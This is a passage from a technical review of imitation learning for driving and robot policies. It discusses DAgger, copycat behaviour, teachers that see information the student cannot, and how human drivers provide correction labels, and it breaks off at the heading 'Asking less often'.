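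With 1,000 queries, DAgger closed 82% to 91% of the gap between the two-observation clone and the expert on Ant, Reacher, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. It closed 56% of the gap on Hopper. On Humanoid, it closed only 6% with half a million queries. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible for any learner to close, because the expert had access to velocities and forces that the learner did not.

It is hard to say how much of DAgger's gain came from curing copycat behaviour. The second observation raised the clone's reward on five of the six tasks, so the usual symptom, worse performance with more information, is mostly absent. The evidence of copying is that the clones' actions were unusually easy to predict from their earlier ones. DAgger would also have taught the robots to recover from ordinary stumbles, and we can't tell from a higher reward how much each effect contributed.

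Wen and colleagues test this more directly by measuring how accurately a separate network can recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. On Hopper, the error was 0.00038 for the clone and 0.00597 for a policy trained with their own remedy, so the remedy had removed most of the surplus information about the previous action. They do not report this test for DAgger.

That remedy uses only recordings, with no expert queries. During training, an opposing network tries to recover the previous action from the policy's features, and the policy learns features that make this difficult. The opposing network also receives the current action as input, so the policy is not penalized for keeping information that helps predict what the expert does next. The full version also limits how much information the features can carry. It scored 1,296 on Walker2d, well above DAgger with 100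 queries and well below DAgger with 1,000. On HalfCheetah, it came close to DAgger with 1,000 queries.

With 100 interactions, the method of de Haan and colleagues earned less reward than the ordinary two-observation clone on all four tasks where Wen and colleagues could run it, although it had outperformed DAgger in the original experiments. Wen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of splitting these observations into separate variables.

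Spencer and colleagues read the same paper as support for better-trained clones. They say that a version that limits the information in the features, but has no opposing network, earns a reward similar to DAgger's in many of the experiments. That holds for Ant and HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d this version earned 962, while DAgger with 1,000 queries earned 2,170.

### Swerving an expert is a different experiment

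The driving results that de Haan and colleagues reprinted come from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The policy combined a camera image from Grand Theft Auto V with an overhead drawing of the traffic, which in some versions also showed the car's recent path. The expert was the game's navigation system, which supplied 2.5 million frames. The researchers tested each policy on ten drives at each of eight new locations.

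When the policy's input included its past path, it predicted held-out driving better, but its average distance between interventions by the game's driver was only 144.92, against 268.95 without the path. The pattern was the same when the overhead drawing was turned so that north was always at the top. Perplexity was 0.853 with the path and 0.969 without it, and the distance was 96.70 with the path and 235.85 without it. Adding a road map instead of the past path cut the distance by 19% in one orientation and 9% in the other. The past path cut it by 46% and 59%, so the harm is unlikely to come simply from a busier picture.

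The training data already included some recovery driving. Every 30 seconds, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the expert's action, then removed the noisy frames and kept the expert's corrections. They describe this as inspired by DAgger, but the learner never drove during training, so the labelling was not on-policy. The resulting data can show how an expert steers back after a random swerve. It will very rarely show a car that has been braking at a green light for ten seconds, because the expert pulls away as soon as it has control. A copycat policy does get into that position, and DAgger would record it with the label "throttle".

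The noise also came only once every 360 frames, or 30 seconds at 12 frames a second. The result shows that occasional disturbances to the expert's driving did not prevent the problem, but not whether expert labels on the learner's own drives would have. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor driving to cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data, and they did not alter the past path to see whether the policy was copying it.

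Biswas and colleagues saw a camera policy set off at a red light. The policy was a student from *Learning by Cheating*, a method in which a privileged teacher labels the student's own drives. However, they used a later release of the code, and their paper does not establish that the student in that release drove during training. Their observation is therefore a warning about such students, but it does not test whether on-policy labels remove causal confusion.

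They also blurred small patches of the student's image and measured how much its output changed. In one scene, where the car was stopped at a light, blurring the base of the traffic light's pole changed the output most. They then retrained the student to respond more to where a driver would look. Training with simulated gaze raised its driving score from 7.01 to 10.76 out of 100, but the overlap between the patches that influenced it and where real drivers looked stayed at 0.13. With human gaze as the only training signal, the overlap rose to 0.22, but the driving score fell to 0.42. So a better driving score is poor evidence that a policy has started to use the right cues.

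### What a decisive driving test would measure

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trained a driving policy with on-policy expert labels, then changed a misleading cue and measured how the policy responded before and after. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) instead examines planners that are already trained. *CausalVAD* tests a planner in scenes designed to induce causal confusion, but its remedy is an extra training module rather than expert labels.

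A way to do the measurement in such an experiment already exists. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited real camera frames with a pedestrian near the car's path, making two versions of each. One version removed the pedestrian, which should change the plan if the car would otherwise come too close. The other made the scene look like night, which they treat as irrelevant to the plan. Using both edits matters because a policy that ignored its camera entirely would pass the lighting test.

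Six released policies were tested on 246 scenes from Singapore. Removing the pedestrian moved the planned path further than changing the lighting did in only 4% to 23% of scenes, depending on the policy. The car was standing still in most of these scenes, so an unchanged plan was often correct. The policies were therefore also tested with the car's speed input set to 4 or 8 metres per second. This produced 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's position. Including the pedestrian shifted the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

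Some of this may be due to the test. The policies planned once from a fixed frame, so they could not brake a moment later. The altered speed also did not match what the cameras showed. Darkness is somewhat relevant too, since a careful driver may slow down at night. Yang and colleagues compared finished policies with one another, so their results cannot show what any particular kind of training changed.

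In a simulator, a privileged teacher could solve part of this problem by answering in the edited scene too. Let *s* be a state and *s*ᵏ the same state with cue *k* set by hand. The policy's reliance on the cue is then the error that the edit adds:

$$\Delta_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\ell\big(\pi(s^k), \pi^*(s^k)\big) - \ell\big(\pi(s), \pi^*(s)\big)\right]$$

A good driver brakes harder at a higher speed, and this measure does not penalise a policy for doing the same, because the teacher's answer changes too. It should test every policy on the same fixed set of states, so that differences in where the policies drive do not affect the result. It also needs a matching test that changes the real causes, such as turning the light green, to catch policies that respond to nothing.

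The experiment would compare three policies with the same network: a clone, a clone given extra expert recordings, and a policy given the same number of expert labels on its own drives. The second policy is needed because extra data may help regardless of who was driving when it was collected. If on-policy labelling removes causal confusion, Δ should fall towards zero for the third policy and stay higher for the other two. If the third policy drives better but its Δ does not fall, it has learned to recover from its mistakes but still relies on the wrong cue.

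The result would also depend on which cue is tested. If the argument about post-boxes is right, on-policy labels will lower Δ for the car's own speed or last action, but leave it almost unchanged for a post-box that stands beside every stop line in the training town.

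## What if the teacher reacts to things the learner cannot see?

A privileged teacher can label any state the student reaches, but the label may depend on something the student cannot see. Two identical camera images can then have different labels, and collecting more labels does not help the student tell which one applies.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Take an invented example. A car approaches a parked van at 50 km/h, and in 5% of cases a pedestrian stands hidden behind the van, about to step out. The teacher reads the pedestrian's position from the simulator. It brakes at 6 m/s² when someone is there and drives on otherwise. The student's camera shows the same van every time. If the student minimises squared error, it settles on the braking *a* that minimises

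$$0.95\,a^2 + 0.05\,(a-6)^2,$$

which is 0.3 m/s². After three seconds of such gentle braking, the car is still travelling at 47 km/h. If the pedestrian then steps out ten metres ahead, the car hits them at about 25 km/h even if it brakes at 6 m/s² immediately. From 30 km/h, it would have stopped within six metres.

A careful driver slows down before every such van because someone might be behind it. The teacher never demonstrates this, since its input always shows whether anyone is there. On-policy queries don't help, because when the student drives up to the van, the teacher's label is still 6 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest. Further rounds only estimate the same average more precisely. Once the pedestrian is visible, the labels and the image agree, and the student learns to brake hard at that point, which is too late.

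Other losses cause different mistakes. A student that minimises the absolute error never brakes for the van, because most labels are 0. One that learns the probability of each action and samples from those probabilities brakes hard in one step out of 20, whether or not anyone is there.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the one a student learns by imitating it the "imitation gap". They prove that a student flexible enough to fit any function of its own observation *o* learns

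$$\pi_{IL}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_T(s) \mid o_S(s) = o\right],$$

the average of the teacher's action probabilities over all states *s* that look the same to the student. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, prove a similar result for students that drive during training. The student's driving can change how often each state enters the average, but the result is still an average.

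Averaging is especially harmful when the student needs to explore. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with a goal at one end, where the student sees only a few squares around itself. The student should walk one way until the end comes into view, then turn back if the goal isn't there. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, so a student that imitates the teacher steps left or right at random until it happens to come near an end. In a two-dimensional version, students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher could see exactly as far as they could, and much worse when it could see even slightly further.

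Warrington and colleagues built a driving version of this problem in CARLA, in which a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half the trials. Their hand-written teacher slows down near the truck if the child is there and otherwise drives at the speed limit. A student with a forward-facing camera, trained with DAgger on this teacher's labels, learned quickly but often hit the child.

Training on recordings of the teacher's own driving adds a second problem. In the van example, the recorded car slows before the van only when someone is behind the van, so its speed reveals whether someone is there. A student that receives its own speed as input can learn to brake hard whenever it is already slowing. When the student drives, however, it brakes slightly at every van, so slowing no longer indicates that someone is there. On-policy labels remove this misleading correlation, but the student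 still brakes at 0.3 m/s².

### When the student can find out later

Hidden information does less harm if the learner can recover it from something else. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) considers a driver who hears other cars' horns, which video recordings leave out. It gives an algorithm that uses a causal graph to determine whether a learner can imitate an expert whose inputs differ from its own.

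Sometimes the learner can infer the hidden information during the drive. Suppose the teacher knows how slippery the road is and brakes early for a junction when there is ice. The camera doesn't show the ice, but the learner can detect it by braking lightly, because the car slows less than it should. A learner with a memory of the last few seconds could be unsure at first and then drive as the teacher would.

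Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study this kind of problem. A hidden context *c*, such as the grip of the road, stays fixed throughout a drive and affects what happens. The student has to infer it from its history *h*, the states and actions so far. If the expert was driving, the correct inference is

$$p(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i<t} \pi^*(a_i \mid c, s_i)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c).$$

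The factor π\* is the probability that an expert who knows *c* would take the recorded action, and 𝒯 is the probability of the state that followed. Both are evidence about the context. Early braking suggests ice, and so does a weak response to the brakes. But if the student was driving, it chose its actions without knowing *c*, so they say nothing about the road beyond their effects. The correct inference then leaves out π\*:

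$$p(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i<t} \mathcal{T}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c).$$

A student trained on recordings learns to treat the teacher's braking as evidence about the road, and it goes on treating its own braking the same way when it drives. If it happens to brake late, it takes that as a sign that the road is dry.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this mistake "self-delusion". They argue that a policy should treat its past actions as interventions, like the technician's switch that turned on the brake light. Their example is a game with five levers. One lever pays out 75% of the time and the other four pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which lever is good and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The learner has seen how the expert plays but doesn't know which lever is good.

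Suppose the learner pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. Its estimate of the chance that lever 3 is the good one should fall from 20% to 8%. But if the learner treats the pull as if the expert had made it, the pull favours lever 3 over any other by six to one, while the loss counts against it by only three to one, so the estimate rises to 33%. After five losing pulls of lever 3 in a row, the estimate reaches 89%, when it should be about 0.1%.

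Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, with 20 pulls per run. The learner settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs when it treated its own pulls as evidence, while treating them as interventions led it to pull mostly the right lever by the end of all three.

On-policy labelling teaches the second kind of inference without anyone writing down the formula. The student pulls a lever, that pull goes into the history, and the expert then names the lever it would have pulled itself. Because the student chose without knowing the good lever, its choice is connected to the expert's answer only through the wins and losses that follow, so over many games the student learns to give the choice itself no weight.

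Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger collects its labels in much the same way but for a different reason, and that its usual advantage shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the expert. A more flexible network or a larger archive of recordings doesn't remove the bias from hidden information. A recording shows what the expert did after its own action, not what it would have done after the student's. Switching to another recording that begins with the student's action doesn't solve this, because the hidden context may differ.

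DAgger keeps the expert's first recordings in its dataset, where past actions are evidence of what the expert saw. If the student can't tell from a history whether it or the expert was driving, the false inference should fade over several rounds rather than disappear after the first.

### What the guarantee requires

Swamy and colleagues compare the average reward per step of learner and expert over an ever longer drive. Their guarantee for on-policy methods has two main conditions. The history must eventually reveal enough about the context to judge actions as the expert would, and the learner's class must contain a policy whose errors vanish as that evidence comes in. The cost of recovering from one mistake, which they write as *H* and which plays the same part as *u*, must also stay limited. For a method like DAgger, the long-run difference in average reward is then at most

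$$\epsilon_{on}(\infty)\,H,$$

where ε_on(∞) is the error that remains on the learner's own drives after a long time. Early errors drop out. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors from the whole drive, and Swamy and colleagues prove that some problems are as bad as this bound allows. In those problems, a clone may never make up for its first mistakes, even if its error on the expert's recordings falls to zero.

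They also tested the two formulas on a lever game with 2,000 pulls. The formula that ignores the learner's own actions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. With the other formula, a slight change in noise could turn success into failure, and a failing learner kept pulling its first lever, which was right in only one game out of five. These learners used the exact formulas instead of trained networks, so the test supports the argument but does not show that DAgger learns the right inference.

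Two tests with simulated robots used trained networks. In one, a running robot had to keep to a target speed that only the expert knew, while the learner was told whether it was too slow or too fast. Giving the clone its last five steps as input lowered its reward, but giving DAgger's learner the same history caused no sharp drop. The history also ended up improving DAgger's predictions of the expert's actions. In the other test, the learner was told the target speed after 200 steps, and the on-policy learners' errors then fell more than the clones'. Each result comes from only four training runs.

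Information that only the teacher can see is another possible cause of copycat behaviour, and is the kind of hidden confounder that Spencer and colleagues allowed for. In this case, the past action contains information that the current observation lacks, so even a clone with unlimited data would learn to rely on it. Swamy and colleagues therefore doubt that remedies based only on recordings, such as Wen and colleagues' opposing network, can come with strong guarantees.

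The van example does not meet their conditions. Nothing in the student's history shows whether someone is behind the van, and finding out what was behind one van does not help the student predict what is behind the next. When the pedestrian does appear, a collision may be unavoidable, so *H* is very large. We can ignore a few losing pulls of a lever when we measure a long-run average, but we can't ignore a collision.

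Swamy and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that interactive imitation with a memory leads to a policy known as QMDP. This policy chooses each action as if all its uncertainty would disappear at the next step. It therefore doesn't account for the benefit of slowing down now in case later observations reveal a problem.

### Retraining the teacher

Warrington and colleagues adapt the teacher to the student's limits. Their guarantee for ordinary imitation requires the two policies to be "identifiable", meaning the student can reproduce the teacher's action probabilities exactly. They use two grid games to show that even a small difference can greatly reduce the student's score. In Frozen Lake, the teacher knows where the ice is weak and crosses the lake, while the student can't see the weak spot and should walk around. In Tiger Door, the student should first press a button that reveals where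 the goal is. Each step loses 2 points, reaching the goal earns 20 and hitting the hazard loses 100.

| Game | Teacher's reward | Student that imitates it | Best possible for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

A2D (adaptive asymmetric DAgger) repeats three steps. The student drives, at first sharing control with the teacher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the teacher to raise the reward that a student imitating it would earn. Finally, the student trains on the adjusted teacher's labels. In the van example, a teacher that brakes only for actual pedestrians produces a student that hits them. The student's reward rises if the teacher slows down before every van, so training pushes the teacher towards doing so, even though a driver who could see behind the van would gain nothing from it.

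A2D reached the best possible reward in both games. In the CARLA test it learned more slowly than plain imitation, but the student avoided collisions and earned more reward. The method takes less computation than reinforcement learning on camera images because trial and error adjusts only the teacher, a small network whose input in this test was six numbers.

A2D needs a teacher network that training can change. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that this excludes a fixed expert, and that the student gets little useful help until the teacher has learned the task. Many of the best CARLA experts are hand-written programs, so A2D can't adjust them directly.

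### Adding a reward

Weihs and colleagues leave the teacher alone and let the student ignore it in some states. Their method, ADVISOR, combines the imitation loss with a reinforcement learning loss, using a weight *w* for each state:

$$w(s)\,\ell_{imitation}(s) + \left(1-w(s)\right)\ell_{reward}(s), \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha d(s)}.$$

To find the weight, they train a second output of the student's network purely by imitation. The distance *d* measures how far this output is from the teacher's answer, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as *d* grows. The student therefore copies the teacher where imitation can reproduce the teacher's answers, and learns mainly from reward elsewhere.

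In one test, opening the right one of several doors earns 2 points and opening a wrong one loses 2. Another door has a secret code and always earns 1. The teacher knows the right door and opens it, but a student that doesn't know which door is right should learn the code instead. Pure imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning scored 0, and the best combination of the two without ADVISOR scored −0.17. ADVISOR scored 1, the most a student without the teacher's knowledge can expect.

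ADVISOR's gains were less consistent in realistic indoor scenes. When the task was to reach a given position, the student succeeded in 88.2% of trials with ADVISOR, 79.0% with reinforcement learning alone and 76.7% with imitation alone. When the task was to find an object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better by the end of training (31.6% against 29.9%), though ADVISOR learned much faster. None of the tests involved driving.

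A rare hazard would make the weight hard to set. If the second output learns that the teacher brakes at 5% of vans, then "drive on" has a probability of 0.95, and the usual distance measure gives *w* = 0.95^α in the cases without a pedestrian. Imitation's weight in those cases is 0.95 with α = 1 and still 0.36 with α = 20, so the student could still learn mostly to drive on when it sees a van. Weihs and colleagues also consider measuring the distance over all states that look alike to the student, which would give every van the same weight.

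Privileged information can also be used without putting it in the labels. In an asymmetric actor-critic, the policy receives only the student's observations and learns from reward. The simulator's true state goes to the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and is used only during training. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes this approach as widely used for robots that train in simulation, and *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) applies the same principle to robots that have to act in order to see. The policy never has to copy a decision based on something it can't observe, but it loses the detailed supervision that makes imitation fast. In Warrington and colleagues' two grid games, such a method did not learn to play well within the training budget.

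### LEAD and the three asymmetries

Engineers can also rewrite a hand-written expert. In *LEAD* (2025), Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues modified PDM-Lite, a rule-based CARLA expert, to try to reduce three differences between what the expert and the student know.

PDM-Lite reacts to road users that the student's sensors can't detect. The LEAD expert ignores road users that the student can't see, based on the student's camera view, the road users' size, the weather and the time of day. It also stops only for traffic lights that are in view. The student often can't see speed limit signs, so the expert drives no faster than the vehicles around it.

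The second difference is uncertainty. PDM-Lite can safely pass close to other vehicles because it knows their exact speed and acceleration, whereas a student has to estimate both. The LEAD expert brakes for visible hazards nearby even if their predicted paths don't cross its own. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and when it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as larger than they are.

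Limiting what the teacher can see would not be enough in the van example. If the teacher could not detect the pedestrian either, it would answer "drive on" every time. The student could copy it exactly, but neither would slow down. The teacher also needs a rule to be cautious around places where someone might be hiding.

The third difference, intent, concerns the route. The expert follows a detailed path, while the student receives only the next of several widely spaced target points. If that point is in the neighbouring lane, it doesn't specify when to change lanes, and the student tended to steer straight for it regardless of traffic. Nguyen and colleagues fixed this by changing the student. They removed a small final module that gave the target too much influence over the planned path, and fed the target in earlier, alongside the sensor data. They then supplied the previous, current and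 next points instead of one.

The table gives driving scores after each change. All the students learned from recordings, and those in the first two rows used the same network and the same amount of data.

| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5, trained on PDM-Lite | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| TransFuser v5, trained on LEAD | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| Target point fed in earlier | 40.70 | 87.26 |
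| Three target points | 42.13 | 89.29 |

The new expert accounts for more than half of the total gain on Longest6, which has long routes, but only a quarter on Bench2Drive, which has short ones. The last gain on Longest6 is small compared with the variation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues changed visibility and uncertainty together, so we can't tell from their results which mattered more.

The LEAD expert produced the better student, although it drove no better than PDM-Lite. Both experts scored 73 on Longest6, where route completion was 93% for LEAD and 100% for PDM-Lite. On Bench2Drive, LEAD scored 96.8 and PDM-Lite 97.0. LEAD's advantage as a teacher therefore seems to be that a student can copy it more easily.

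With more data, a larger network and extra sensors, the student scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6. In a town left out of training, on routes averaging 12 kilometres, it scored 2.65, against 36.30 for PDM-Lite. Matching the teacher to the student's view did not prepare the student for a new town.

It also does not replace practice in recovering from mistakes. The old target point had pulled the car back to the route after it drifted, and the student strayed more often once that pull was weaker. Because the student's training data came almost entirely from driving on the route, it had trouble returning after larger deviations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as a next step.

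## How do human drivers correct a learning policy, and how good are their labels?

In DAgger, a human expert has to keep showing how they would steer while the learner steers the car. If the learner drifts towards the kerb, the expert might turn a wheel a few degrees to the left. The program records that angle as the label, but the car keeps drifting because the learner is in control, so the expert will probably turn the wheel further. The extra angle is partly the right response to a car that is now closer to the kerb and partly a reaction to a wheel that seems not to work, and the label doesn't separate the two.

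Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* that people need to feel the car respond to steer well. Mixing the expert's control with the network's does not solve this. If the expert has control with probability β at each step, the car carries out only some of the person's commands, which feels like a lag in the steering. People adapt to a lag, often by overcorrecting, just as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate while trying to steady it. Ahn, Kim and Park (2022) add in *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* that drivers decide how much further to turn the wheel from its current position, rather than choosing an absolute steering angle. This is hard when a network is choosing that position.

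### Labelling a video afterwards

The person could instead label a recording of the learner's drive. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a robot arm, not a car. The arm could only rotate and extend, and it had to push one of four objects on a table away from the others, using images from an overhead camera.

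Ten students each gave 20 demonstrations by steering the arm with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, labelled 40 of the arm's own attempts in two rounds of 20. To label an attempt, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved, while an overlay showed the size of the movement. The researchers tested each policy 30 times. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, while those trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled attempts succeeded about 40%.

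The labels may have been poor, or the states may have been harder to learn from. The arm's mistakes took it into positions where it had to back out or change direction sharply, which rarely happened in the demonstrations. To help separate these explanations, a follow-up test had five of the students steer the arm through five demonstrations each, then try to reproduce their own commands with the mouse. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotation but only 0.22 for extension, so the extension labels account for about 5% of the variation in the original commands. The arm's mistakes can't explain this mismatch, because the students had done the steering themselves.

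Random errors alone would probably not have done so much damage. Laskey and colleagues ran simulations in 100 small grid worlds with an automated expert. When they randomised each label with a probability of 0.3, a flexible policy needed more data but still reached the expert's level, whether it learned from on-policy labels or demonstrations. The human labels may have contained consistent errors, which more data would not average out, or 60 trajectories may have been too few.

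### Late and exaggerated steering

Labels recorded live from a steering wheel can be consistently wrong too. A driver who reacts half a second late at 50 km/h gives the label for the start of a bend when the car is already seven metres into it. If every label is late by the same amount, the learner learns to start its turns late.

Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), in *MIND MELD*, measured people's labeling habits in a driving simulator. They showed 76 people prerecorded drives, some successful and some not, and asked them to turn a wheel the way the car should have steered. A planner had worked out a collision-free path from each position, and a controller had computed the steering needed to follow it, so the researchers could compare every label with a correct answer. People differed in how far they turned the wheel and in how early or late they turned it.

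The researchers used these differences to train a network that corrects the labels. The network takes a person's steering shortly before and after each moment, together with a few numbers that describe that person's habits, and estimates the gap between the label and the correct answer. It improved the labels by 37.6% for 42 new people, who first labelled the same recorded drives so that the network could learn their habits.

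Each of the 42 people then trained three policies to drive to a large orange ball without hitting anything. All three started from the same demonstration, after which one learned from further demonstrations (cloning), one from DAgger with the person's raw labels (ordinary DAgger), and one from DAgger with corrected labels. Drives ended an average of 28.2 from the ball with cloning, 24.8 with ordinary DAgger and 20.4 with corrected labels. The policies trained on corrected labels reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those trained with ordinary DAgger. Correction tended to help most when a person's labels came late, though the correlation was modest (0.36).

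In this experiment, unlike the one with the robot arm, flawed human labels were therefore still more useful than extra demonstrations. The two experiments used very different tasks and ways of giving labels. Turning a wheel while the car moves is closer to normal driving than using a mouse with a slowed-down video. Participants didn't rate labelling as clearly more work than demonstrating, but they were mostly students in their early twenties. The correction method also needs practice drives with known answers, which are much easier to produce in a simulator than on a road.

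### Letting the driver take over

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) avoids the unresponsive wheel by recording people only while they are actually driving. Kelly and colleagues' procedure is:

1. Train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the policy drive while the expert watches.
3. When the expert judges the situation unsafe, the expert takes over, drives back to a safe position and returns control.
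4. Add the expert's driving during the takeover to the dataset, and nothing from the policy's driving.
5. Retrain on all the data and return to step 2.

Let *g*(*s*) be 1 when the expert has control in state *s* and 0 otherwise. In round *i*, the car follows

$$\pi_i(s) = g(s)\,\pi^*(s) + (1-g(s))\,\hat\pi_i(o(s)),$$

and the new data are

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o(s), \pi^*(s)) : g(s) = 1\}.$$

The person therefore keeps control for as long as necessary, whereas original DAgger picks the driver at random at every step.

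The takeovers also calibrate a warning signal. The policy consists of several networks trained for the same task, and their outputs differ more in unfamiliar situations. Kelly and colleagues measure this "doubt" as

$$d(o) = \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C(o)) \rVert_2,$$

where *C*(*o*) is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. The formula combines the variances in steering and speed into one number. The program saves the doubt at the start of every takeover, and the threshold is the average over the last quarter of these values. Earlier takeovers don't count because they corrected policies that were less like the finished one.

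Because the threshold is an average, some of those last takeovers must have happened when doubt was below it. An automatic system that handed over control only when doubt was above the threshold would have missed them. Kelly and colleagues suggest such a system as future work, but they use the threshold only to judge where the finished policy is likely to drive badly.

### Simulated obstacles and a real car

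The task was to drive along a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres, in either lane. The policy's input was seven numbers, with no camera images: the car's position across the road, its heading and speed, its distance from each edge of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane.

A human expert supplied 10,000 labels for the initial clone. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger then each received about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In the simulator, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two, with fewer collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the human had control less and less often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering lag had begun to spoil the labels, though they did not measure label quality directly. Even in the last round, their settings for β gave the human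 control at about 44% of steps, so the experiment tested labelling while control constantly switched more than labelling without any control.

The doubt threshold was also tested by starting the finished policy in awkward positions close to an obstacle. The policy had about one collision every 1,650 metres when it started from positions with doubt below the threshold, and one every 130 metres when doubt was above it. The threshold could therefore separate more dangerous situations from less dangerous ones for this policy, even when the situations were fairly similar.

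The real-vehicle test used an MG-GS car with a laser scanner and precise positioning, but the road and obstacles existed only in software. A safety driver monitored the car while a second person, who could see the simulated road, drove with an extra wheel and pedals. Turning this wheel took control from the policy, and pressing a button gave it back.

| Policy | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
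| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The test used five obstacle layouts. Judging by the published rates, the cloned and DAgger policies each drove about a kilometre. If HG-DAgger's policy drove as far, its zero collisions would still be compatible with a true rate of up to three per kilometre, at the 95% confidence level. Kelly and colleagues say there was too little data for firm conclusions. The result still shows that the takeover procedure can work in a full-sized car, at a test site and with a policy that did not have to interpret images.

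### What a takeover leaves out

Takeover labels start only after the driver has noticed a problem and reacted. In the earlier example, a car pointing one degree off course at 35 km/h drifts half a metre in three seconds. If the driver takes over at that point, the policy has already made 30 decisions without a label. DAgger would have labelled all of them, starting with a very small correction.

The return to the lane doesn't fill this gap, because when the car is again 20 centimetres off centre, it is pointing inwards and the driver is straightening the wheel. The dataset therefore has labels for a car returning at 20 centimetres, but not for one still drifting out at that distance. A policy trained on this data might learn to recover well from large deviations without learning to prevent them. This follows from how HG-DAgger records its data, although Kelly and colleagues did not test how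 much it matters.

The same gap affects copycat behaviour, where the takeover can even favour the wrong rule. In the earlier frame count, "repeat the last action" was right in 99% of recorded frames and "look at the road" in 97%. DAgger's labels made "look at the road" the more accurate rule, because repeating the last action was wrong in every frame where the policy kept braking at a green light.

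Suppose instead that a driver takes over for 100 frames. In the first frame, the last action was the policy's braking, so repeating it is wrong. From the second frame on, the last action is the driver's own, and repeating it is again right about 99% of the time. Overall, repeating the last action is right in about 98 frames, and looking at the road is right in 97. With these invented numbers, looking at the road is right more often only in takeovers shorter than about five seconds. Longer takeovers are mostly ordinary expert driving, the kind of data from which the policy learned the shortcut.

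The evidence is stronger against a shortcut based on speed, because the car stays slow for a moment after the driver presses the throttle. Keeping only the first second or two of each takeover would also help. But takeover labels correct copycat behaviour less effectively than labels on the policy's own driving, even though both methods begin with the same mistake.

Some methods also learn from the times when the driver doesn't intervene. Schrum and colleagues mention one called Expert Intervention Learning. If the driver lets the policy carry on, its actions were probably acceptable. But this assumption fails just before a takeover, when the policy has already made its mistake and the driver hasn't yet reacted. A method that counts those actions as correct trains the policy to repeat the mistake. Leaving out the last few seconds before a takeover avoids this, but then the states where the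 mistake occurred have no label. Asking the driver to label them afterwards brings back the problems of the video experiment.

Drivers can also take over too early. Ahn and colleagues expect experts to avoid a dangerous situation as soon as they see it coming, so the data would contain few near-collisions. No one can tell from the recording whether the policy would have recovered by itself, because the driver prevented the situation from developing.

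### Pointing instead of steering

Ahn and colleagues found a way to get labels from a person while the policy drives a real car. Their expert doesn't name a steering angle, but clicks on the point in the camera image that the car should head for. A simple controller then calculates the steering angle

$$\delta = \tan^{-1}\!\left(\frac{2L\sin\theta}{d}\right),$$

where *L* is the distance between the car's axles, *d* is the distance to the chosen point and θ is the angle between that point and the car's heading. The car also drives faster when the point is further away. A good target stays a good target whatever the wheel is doing, so the expert doesn't need to feel the steering.

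The policy also chooses a point, and the program compares it with the expert's at each moment. The policy drives as long as the two points are close enough. When they are too far apart and the policy is uncertain, the car heads for the expert's point and the program saves that point as a label. The researchers set the permitted gap as wide as they could without risking a collision, to collect more near-misses than a cautious driver would have allowed.

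The training route was about 230 metres long, in one car park, and was driven in both directions. The initial clone was trained on 6,425 labels. Five rounds of DAgger added 9,845 more, which is only about eight minutes of expert control at 20 labels a second. New labels fell from 3,258 in the first round to 731 in the fifth, while the policy's share of the driving rose from 44% to 90%.

But the expert did more work than the short recordings suggest, because they had to keep choosing a point throughout the drive for the program to compare the two points. The car's top speed was 2.2 metres per second (8 km/h), and the method assumed stationary obstacles and no junctions. A person would have much less time to choose a point at normal road speeds, and a single point doesn't specify whether to give way to a cyclist before driving there.

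### Asking less often

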